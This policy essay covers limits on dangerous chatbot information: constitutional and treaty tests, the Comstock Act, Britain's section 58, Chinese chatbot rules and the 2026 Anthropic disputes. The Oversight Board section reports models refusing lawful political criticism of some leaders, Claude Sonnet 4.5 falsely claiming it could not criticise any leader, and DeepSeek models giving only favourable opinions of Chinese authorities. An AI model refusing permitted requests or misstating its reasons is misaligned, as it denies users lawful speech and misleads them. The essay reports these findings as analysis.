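| Ban on chatbot answers about | If answers are fully protected speech | If chatbots are tools for speech |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a biological weapon | Probably survives, with good evidence | Very likely survives |
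| All advanced virology | Probably fails | Could go either way |
| Political theories that an official calls dangerous | Fails | Fails |

Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down a law against AI criticism of the government, so even the weaker protection covers the last row. They disagree with Volokh and Barthold mostly about the middle row, which matters because some of the help AI gives is with ordinary laboratory work, such as growing cells. A law broad enough to withhold that help would be hard to defend unless courts accept Salib's view. A narrow ban could be defended even if courts treat chatbot output as speech.

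### The international test

Most other countries have no equivalent of strict scrutiny, but the great majority have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966. Article 19 gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", through any medium and across borders. Because it explicitly protects receiving information, a lawyer can apply it to a chatbot without first deciding whether anyone is speaking.

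Article 19(3) allows a government to restrict this freedom if the restriction passes three tests. The first is legality, which means the restriction must be set out in a law. The UN committee that interprets the treaty has said that the law must be clear enough for people to tell what it forbids, and may not give officials unlimited discretion. Second, the restriction must serve an aim from a fixed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate. The committee expects a government to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and to use the least intrusive measure that would work.

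The ban on expert help with biological weapons would clearly have a legitimate aim, since an epidemic threatens public health, national security and other people's lives. Whether it passed the legality test would depend on its wording. "Expert help" alone is too vague, because a company couldn't know whether the term covered advice on keeping cells alive. A published list of the pathogens and kinds of help covered would be clearer. Naming the pathogens need not add much danger, since the United States already publishes a list of dangerous agents that laboratories must register to hold. A secret rule would fail the legality test, however sensible it was.

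Necessity would be the hardest part to prove, for much the same reasons as under strict scrutiny. The government would have to explain why DNA screening and laws against preparing an attack were not enough, and show that the chatbot's help added to what people could get from an open-weight model. It could reasonably argue that no single measure stops everyone. Proportionality would depend on how much the ban burdened honest users. A ban that let vaccine researchers get answers through trusted access within days would have a good chance of being upheld. If they had to wait for months, or if public health laboratories abroad could not apply, the same ban would be much harder to justify. A ban on all virology answers would almost certainly fail, because milder rules could protect people nearly as well.

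The treaty gives less protection than American law to offensive opinions. Article 20 requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war and some kinds of incitement to hatred, a requirement the United States refused to accept when it ratified the treaty in 1992. Protecting "morals" is also a legitimate aim for restricting speech, and an abusive government could call many chatbot answers immoral. The committee can say that a country has gone too far, but it can't force the country to change its law. The United States declared that people could not rely on the treaty directly in its courts. China, whose companies make many of the leading open-weight models, signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

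## Do limits on dangerous information spread to other speech?

Even if courts uphold a ban on expert help with biological weapons, people may worry that it will grow. Prosecutors could apply it to material its drafters didn't mean to cover, legislators could later expand it, and companies could refuse far more than it requires. Patel's warning about the Patriot Act concerned the collection of records, so it doesn't show whether limits on information spread in these ways. Two older laws, one American and one British, offer a better test.

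### The Comstock Act

In 1873 Anthony Comstock, a campaigner against vice, persuaded Congress to ban obscene material from the US mail. The ban included anything intended "for the prevention of conception" and any notice telling people "directly or indirectly" where or how to get it. A sender could go to prison for up to ten years.

Congress nearly exempted doctors from the Comstock Law. Thompson (2025), in *Abortion, Contraception, and the Comstock Law's Original Medical Exemption, 1873–1936*, describes how Senator George Edmunds added an exception for prescriptions from "a physician in good standing". Senator William Buckingham then removed it and assured his colleagues that this made "no material alteration". Senator Roscoe Conkling complained that he could not say for certain what the bill contained. The bill still passed, and the House did not record how individual members voted.

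Congress named contraception in the text of the Comstock Act, so applying the law to it required no broad reading. *Comstockery*, by Siegel and Ziegler, which argues against reviving the law, describes how it was also used against other speech. Comstock became a special agent of the Post Office and used the law against his critics. Ezra Heywood, an anarchist, wrote a pamphlet attacking marriage as oppressive to women and called Comstock a "religious monomaniac". Comstock arrested him in 1877. D. M. Bennett, a newspaper publisher, kept mailing the pamphlet in protest, and a jury convicted him too, although his lawyers argued that its political arguments would not arouse anyone.

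The judge in Bennett's case used a test from an English case, *Hicklin*. Under that test, material was obscene if it tended "to deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to immoral influences. Almost any frank discussion of sex could be found obscene, since the jury had to imagine its effect on the most impressionable reader.

In 1888 Congress extended the law to sealed private letters. Angry spouses, business rivals and neighbours began handing each other's letters to the authorities. Personal disputes led to about 11% of the arrests by Comstock's New York society in the late 1890s, and about 25% between 1908 and 1915. In 1911 postal inspectors confiscated a report by the Chicago Vice Commission, which was itself campaigning against vice.

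A bounty for arrests encouraged some of this. Comstock collected it for years, and it brought him $1,250 in 1875, when the average American earned $776. Enforcement was also selective. Samuel Colgate, who helped run Comstock's society, oversaw a campaign marketing Vaseline as a contraceptive and faced no charges.

Few people went to prison for offences involving contraception or abortion. The historian Shirley Burton found 132 such prosecutions in Chicago over 40 years, with only seven prison sentences. Thompson thinks the law's greatest strength was intimidation. Those figures can't measure that, because a publisher who drops a chapter for fear of arrest doesn't appear in court records.

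Courts did set some limits, which kept the law from becoming a general ban on offensive speech. Judges generally assumed that doctors could discuss contraception privately with their patients. In 1896 the Supreme Court overturned a newspaperman's conviction for calling an opponent filthier than a prostitute, because the insult was coarse but not sexually arousing.

The Comstock Act was very hard to repeal, however. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it in 1878, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, but Congress refused. In a 1936 poll, 70% of Americans wanted information about birth control to be legal, but members of Congress were embarrassed to discuss the subject. A federal appeals court exempted doctors that year, but Congress didn't remove contraception from the law until 1971. The abortion provisions are still in the law. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional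 right to abortion in 2022, activists have asked the government to enforce them as a nationwide ban. Siegel and Ziegler say Congress never enacted such a ban.

The Comstock Act is good evidence that a limit on information can spread to political speech and outlast public support. It is weaker evidence about limits on weapons information, because "obscene" and "immoral" describe an effect on the reader's mind, while an expert can tell a jury whether instructions for a weapon work. But the Act also banned advice on contraception, which was practical information, much of it accurate. Restricting a law to practical information therefore doesn't prevent abuse if legislators can ban any practical information they disapprove of.

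### Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000

The British law is much closer to a rule about dangerous information. Section 58 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned to use it. The accused can offer a "reasonable excuse" as a defence, and if there is enough evidence to raise it, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

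Prosecutors soon tried to broaden the offence. In *K v R* (2008), a Court of Appeal case, a man faced charges over an al-Qaeda training manual and two other texts, one of which argued that Muslims must work for an Islamic state. The prosecution said that a document urging people to commit terrorism counted as useful information, and that an ordinary London street atlas would count too if its owner meant to give it to a terrorist.

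The court rejected both arguments. It held that the information must be likely to give "practical assistance" and must be suspicious enough in itself to call for an explanation. Encouragement alone was not enough. The judges were interpreting a vague statute, and they arrived at Scanlon's distinction between means and reasons.

The same judgment allowed the defence of reasonable excuse for any purpose unconnected with terrorism. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overruled that part in 2009. It pointed out that a burglar caught with the Home Secretary's security plans could otherwise escape conviction by saying he wanted them to steal her jewellery. An excuse now had to be objectively reasonable, which a jury would usually decide. According to Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J* (2009), the Lords also ruled out mental illness and a wish to "wind up" prison officers as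 excuses.

Pa Monde Jobe, a Gambian arrested in Birmingham, first pleaded guilty after a judge indicated a sentence that would free him soon. He withdrew that plea when the Court of Appeal widened the defence, and pleaded guilty again after the House of Lords narrowed it. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), he complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could know in advance what a jury would find reasonable. The court answered that new offences always involve some uncertainty until judges interpret them, and that the Lords had clarified this one.

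Judges and juries have sometimes protected defendants. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the defence could cover someone who meant to use the information to defend others lawfully (LCCSA, *R v AY*, 2010). In 2018 a London jury acquitted Daniel Creagh, who had an online version of the *Anarchist Cookbook* (Hill, *R v Daniel Creagh*, 2018).

Meanwhile, Parliament widened the offence. In 2018 the government proposed extending it to people who viewed such material online three or more times. According to Parallel Parliament (2018), a witness told the committee examining the bill that French judges had twice struck down a similar offence, even though it exempted journalists and academics. The law passed in 2019 dropped the three-view minimum, so a single view can be a crime, and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. But it also stated that journalism and academic research are reasonable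 excuses.

The offence also affects people who seem unlikely to attack anyone. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2022) wrote that Britain's early-stage terrorism offences "net some rather small fishes", including children and many people with autism or poor mental health. Some of them may have been dangerous, and the police can't safely wait to find out. But a law that doesn't require proof of a plan will sometimes punish people who were only curious.

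Two safeguards have restrained section 58. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to each prosecution, and an independent reviewer reports on the terrorism laws every year, as Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains. Jobe objected that a prosecutor's good sense should not excuse a law that is too broad. Anyone planning for a bad government would agree, because it could appoint a prosecutor who consented to everything.

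After 26 years, section 58 still covers practical help and not opinions. Parliament has mainly expanded what people are banned from doing with the information and how long they can spend in prison. Britain restricted the encouragement of terrorism through a separate law in 2006, which also covers people who distribute publications that encourage it indirectly. Parliament passed that law after the London bombings of July 2005 and might well have done so without section 58, though a critic could say that section 58 made it easier to accept.

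### Politics and safety in one list

China's rules for chatbots covered politics from the beginning. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator published a draft that required AI-generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and banned content that contributed to "subversion of state power". The draft also included protections against discrimination and invasions of privacy that many democracies would support, as O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*. But it was only 2,300 characters long and left phrases such as "false information" undefined, which gave officials a lot of discretion.

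The final measures took effect in August 2023. They replaced a requirement that all output be "true and accurate" with a weaker duty to improve accuracy, but kept the rules on socialist values and subversion. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test for compliance. Its appendix puts 31 safety risks in a single list. Inciting subversion and damaging China's image appear beside promoting terrorism, and discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical answers appear further down. The standard mentions biological and chemical weapons only briefly, in its general provisions. Each company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions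 that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

A model can't pass by avoiding politics, so it has to learn acceptable answers. Results for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fit this. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, asked them for flyers and limericks criticising authorities in different places. For five restrictive countries, including China, DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% of requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 35%. For five freer places, they refused 4% and 7%. Yet they almost never refused to give a political opinion. V3.2's 60 opinions about Chinese authorities were all favourable, as were 84% of R1's 56. A refusal rate alone would miss most of this bias. The Board ran both models on cloud servers mainly in the United States, with the cloud companies' extra filters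 off, so the bias was probably in the models' weights.

The Chinese government was already censoring politics, so its rules aren't evidence that limits on dangerous information spread to other speech. But they do show how easily such a limit can become part of a censorship system. A company that already has a list of forbidden subjects, a set of test questions and a required refusal rate can add another subject with little extra work.

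Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi's 2025 comparison, *That Violates My Policies*, gave China by far the lowest score of six jurisdictions for protecting free speech in AI.

| Jurisdiction | Score |
|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% |
| European Union | 91.3% |
| Brazil | 85.8% |
| South Korea | 70.0% |
| India | 58.5% |
| China | 12.0% |

They marked the EU down for broad hate speech rules and a poorly defined "systemic risk", and South Korea for strict defamation laws. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues separately ranked eight models by testing each with 64 controversial but lawful prompts and reviewing company policies and openness. Grok 4 came first with 65.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 31.5%, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, systematically refused the prompts and came last with 21.9%.

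The scores reflect the judgment of a think tank that campaigns for free speech, and another group might weigh hate speech differently. The comparison also covered laws on elections, defamation, hate speech, explicit content and copyright, but not weapons, so it can't show whether countries that restrict weapon instructions go on to restrict opinions.

### Why Claude would criticise some leaders and not others

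American models also refuse some political requests, though no American law requires it. The Oversight Board's full study, published in July 2026, tested ten models from six companies with seven requests, such as writing a protest flyer. Researchers aimed each request at four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia in March, sending each version five times to each model, and got 13,524 usable answers.

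On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive countries. Refusal rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

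Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles every time it was asked. It refused every time to write one against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. In some refusals it falsely said it could not criticise any political leader. The result may not hold for the several newer models Anthropic has released since.

The target country's laws do not explain the refusals well by themselves. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against him. Taiwan has no such law in force, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other freer places. Gemini 3 Pro did cite Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behavior.

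Training data could be part of the explanation. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can affect answers about China. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A model could also have learned from ordinary news reports that criticising the Thai king is dangerous.

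But training data alone can't easily explain why Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries, since the two were probably trained on similar text. Company caution seems the most likely cause of such differences, perhaps by strengthening associations the models had already learned from the data. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer places. That advice is sensible for someone in Bangkok, but when it discourages someone in Brisbane from a lawful protest, it mostly protects the king of Thailand from criticism.

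This is the best evidence that safety measures can restrict other speech even without a law, since a model trained to avoid harm may treat political criticism as harmful. But it is indirect, because the Board didn't test whether safeguards against weapons affect how models handle such criticism. In the Board's tests, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nearly three-quarters of requests to justify or depict violence against leaders. They still wrote every requested flyer and limerick that criticised leaders peacefully, so a developer can evidently train a model to tell the two apart.

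### Pressure from American officials

American officials have pressured AI companies over chatbots' political answers without using a law about dangerous information. In autumn 2025, Google's open-weight model Gemma invented defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and a conservative activist. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that models sometimes make things up, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, according to Mchangama.

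Blackburn had a legitimate complaint, since a false accusation can ruin someone's reputation, and Google had reason to fear a lawsuit. A court could have awarded damages for the false statements without restricting the rest of the model. Instead, ordinary users lost access to all of Gemma's answers, and no judge had considered whether that was justified.

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" used the government's spending power. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to keep out. The order covers government purchases and states that officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold to the private sector. A government may reasonably want accurate tools for its own staff. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company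 that wants federal contracts may change the answers everybody gets.

A year later the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" when answering factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the problem the Oversight Board had measured. Mchangama describes a similar complaint from a Dutch regulator, which warned before the 2025 election that several chatbots' voting advice favoured parties on the far left and far right.

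These officials relied on defamation, purchasing, consumer protection and public criticism. Refusing to pass a law on weapon instructions would not have stopped any of them. But it might deny them another means of pressure, because a company that needs an agency's approval to release a model has a strong reason not to annoy the agency over politics. The federal action against Anthropic in 2026 makes this risk harder to dismiss.

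### Laws that stayed narrow

Some limits on dangerous information have hardly spread. After 27 years, the American law on bomb-making instructions still covers only explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The rules on nuclear secrets have covered only nuclear weapons, materials and energy since 1946. The government has also declassified a great deal, including much of what companies needed to build nuclear power stations.

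Even so, officials have used nuclear secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents about experiments on humans if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A secrecy law can therefore stay limited to one subject while officials use it to hide their own misconduct.

The narrow laws concern physical things, such as bombs or reactors, whose existence isn't a matter of opinion. An official who wants to use these laws against a critic has to connect the critic to one of those things. Laws against "obscene" or "subversive" material don't require such a connection, because what those words cover is a matter of opinion. Section 58 falls somewhere between. Its term "useful" could mean almost anything, and the law stayed close to weapons largely because judges required the information to offer practical assistance.

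Comstock's movement also wanted his law to cover more material, and he earned money from arrests. Hardly anyone wins votes or donations by extending a ban on bomb recipes to new subjects. That might change if companies could use a rule about dangerous biology to keep out competitors, or if a frightened public demanded broader limits after an attack.

Independent courts may do more than a law's wording to keep limits on dangerous information from spreading to other speech. American judges gave Comstock's critics little help in the 1870s, but they protect speech far more strongly now, and many of his prosecutions would fail today. British judges had no First Amendment and still stopped prosecutors from treating propaganda as practical help. China's chatbot rules have no comparable check. With so few laws to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the courts. The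 comparison is probably also biased, because historians write more about laws that went wrong than about laws that worked as intended.

### A record that could settle the question

A government that restricted weapon instructions could publish every prosecution and blocking order under the law, describing the material without giving dangerous details. Outside reviewers with access to the material itself could judge whether it would have given someone practical help. The claim that such limits spread would gain support if a growing share of cases involved history, political argument or criticism of officials, or if legislators added subjects unrelated to mass harm. It would lose support if the cases remained about weapons for ten or fifteen years, under governments of more than one party.

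Researchers could test chatbots much sooner. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic could let them send both versions the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks, 400 to each. If Fable refused more of them, its extra safeguards would be affecting political speech. If both refused equally often, the extra safeguards would probably not be affecting it, but the test would not show whether their shared training makes both versions cautious.

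To test a law's effect, researchers should repeat the requests before and after it comes into force, using models from companies it covers and companies it doesn't. Refusals could rise for other reasons, such as a lawsuit or pressure from a senator, and comparing the two groups would help separate those causes from the law's effect. Researchers should also score the answers models give, because a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 can answer every question about a government without ever criticising it.

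## The United States government and Anthropic in 2026

People on every side of the argument about AI rules cite two actions the US government took against Anthropic in 2026. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Both times, officials relied on laws Congress had written for other purposes.

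### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin's 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the first dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

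Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, which existed only in the contract.

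In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon replied, reasonably for a military, that no supplier should be able to veto a lawful operation.

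On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but still gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military or any other agency. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

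Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Its reasons came from a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

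### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it worried that a global market in computer parts and software had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude suppliers whose technology threatens national security. Both laws require the official to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

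Both also define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or do something similar. They differ in who that someone is and in how the list of acts ends.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How the list ends | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
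| Court that ruled on it | A trial court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost, 25 September 2026 |

In his four-page memo, Michael argued that an AI model is a "black box", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also mentioned that someone at Anthropic had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

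The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then helped fix the problem.

The worry behind the memo is serious. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to follow its principles, and nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Neomi Rao, one of the appeals judges, called it "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. A commander would not want to discover in battle that Claude would refuse a task on principle. That is a reason for the military to stop using Claude, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should not use Claude to do its accounts.

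### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

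By August the government had given up much of its case before Lin. It no longer disputed that Anthropic has no access to models already delivered to the military. It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black box model, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic. It still said it could not trust the company, but Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

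Lin also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job is research and engineering, had written it instead. Lin cancelled the designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, explain. Most of the technical evidence came from an Anthropic employee, but the government had not rebutted it.

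A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The 2018 law covers "any person" who manipulates a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The military will also want newer versions of Claude, which Anthropic will have trained too.

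The majority found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term and not over Anthropic's opinions about AI. The Pentagon had also skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires, saying the matter was urgent. The majority called any mistake there harmless, since Anthropic had objected later and the Pentagon had rejected its objections. A chance to object afterward is a weak safeguard, because an official who has already announced a "final" decision on social media is unlikely to reverse it three weeks later.

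Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it means something deceptive. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters for rules on dangerous information. The majority listed Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the restrictions Anthropic builds into it. On the majority's reading, that safeguard might also count as manipulating a product to deny a function. An official would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary for national security, which seems very unlikely for a refusal to help make nerve gas. But the government did use the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control as evidence against Anthropic. If a company blocked virology because one law required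 it, another agency could cite the block as proof that the company's model was unreliable.

Anthropic had unusually broad support in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs for it. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, who both worry about how governments will use power over AI, signed one together. The only outside brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Some supporters had interests of their own. CCIA is a trade association for companies that the government could target next, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the September ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

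On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

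Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had reason to describe the damage carefully to investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but also had reason to give a high estimate in its lawsuit. The court record does show real harm. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

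### The June export order

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which officials use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

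This order was far broader than usual. It covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States who were not lawful residents, and every organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each customer's nationality. Americans therefore lost access to Fable 5 as well.

The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass the safeguards that stop people from misusing the models. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and officials may have known something worse that they could not reveal. But officials gave the public neither their evidence nor their reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

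A partial release followed on 26 June, and on 30 June the government withdrew the order, 18 days after sending it.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lawyers doubted the order from the start. The main rule it cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That rule has no obvious bearing on civilians in Canada. The letter didn't specify a military intelligence use. It also cited a law on temporary controls for important emerging technologies, which fits AI better but still applies only to exports.

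Sending a model abroad would clearly be an export. American rules also recognise a "deemed export", when someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Showing a foreign engineer the secret design of a jet engine could be one. Someone using Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

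The government's best argument is probably distillation. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers, access to the answers is a slow way of getting the technology. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the object code a computer runs, yet the export rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If giving someone object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, it's hard to see why distillation should make giving them access to a chatbot count as one.

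Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who doubts that weights are speech, suggested that a single answer from a model might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information someone needed to make a controlled item. This approach would suit dangerous information fairly well because it would cover instructions for making controlled equipment but not help with homework. But the letter named the two models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

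The administration had also given up a possible legal basis in May 2025, when the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Even that rule would not have covered conversations with a chatbot.

"Informational materials" such as books and films are exempt from economic sanctions that a president imposes under emergency powers. The June order rested on a different law, so this exemption did not apply to it directly. The export rules have a similar exception for software that is already widely available. Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that exception for Fable 5, which it had released to the public, but less easily for Mythos 5, which it had limited to vetted users.

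A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing that using a model over the internet is not a release of technology and that the order restricted informational materials. The government withdrew the order a week later. Judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, so the courts may never rule on Legion's arguments. The government also backed down in the disputes over *The Progressive*'s bomb article and Daniel Bernstein's encryption program before a higher court could settle the law. Another official could still send the same letter to another company, whose lawyers would know little more about the law than Anthropic's did.

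The strongest objection to the June order doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who gives a foreigner the weights has handed over the technology itself. Once the weights are public, however, the exception for widely available software should protect them. Officials would therefore have to act before publication, which would be a prior restraint much like the one Bernstein fought. People in Washington have also talked about barring Chinese models, but export rules don't cover imports. An older executive order on foreign technology was designed for imports and looks like a better fit, though it would be hard to enforce against a file that people can download from anywhere.

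### What each side takes from these events

The government's defenders can say that it responded quickly to a real danger and then lifted its restrictions. The June order fits this account fairly well. Someone had reported a way around the safeguards on models with strong hacking abilities, and the new testing scheme was voluntary. Congress could hardly have passed a law in 18 days, and the partial release suggests that officials were narrowing the order as they learned more.

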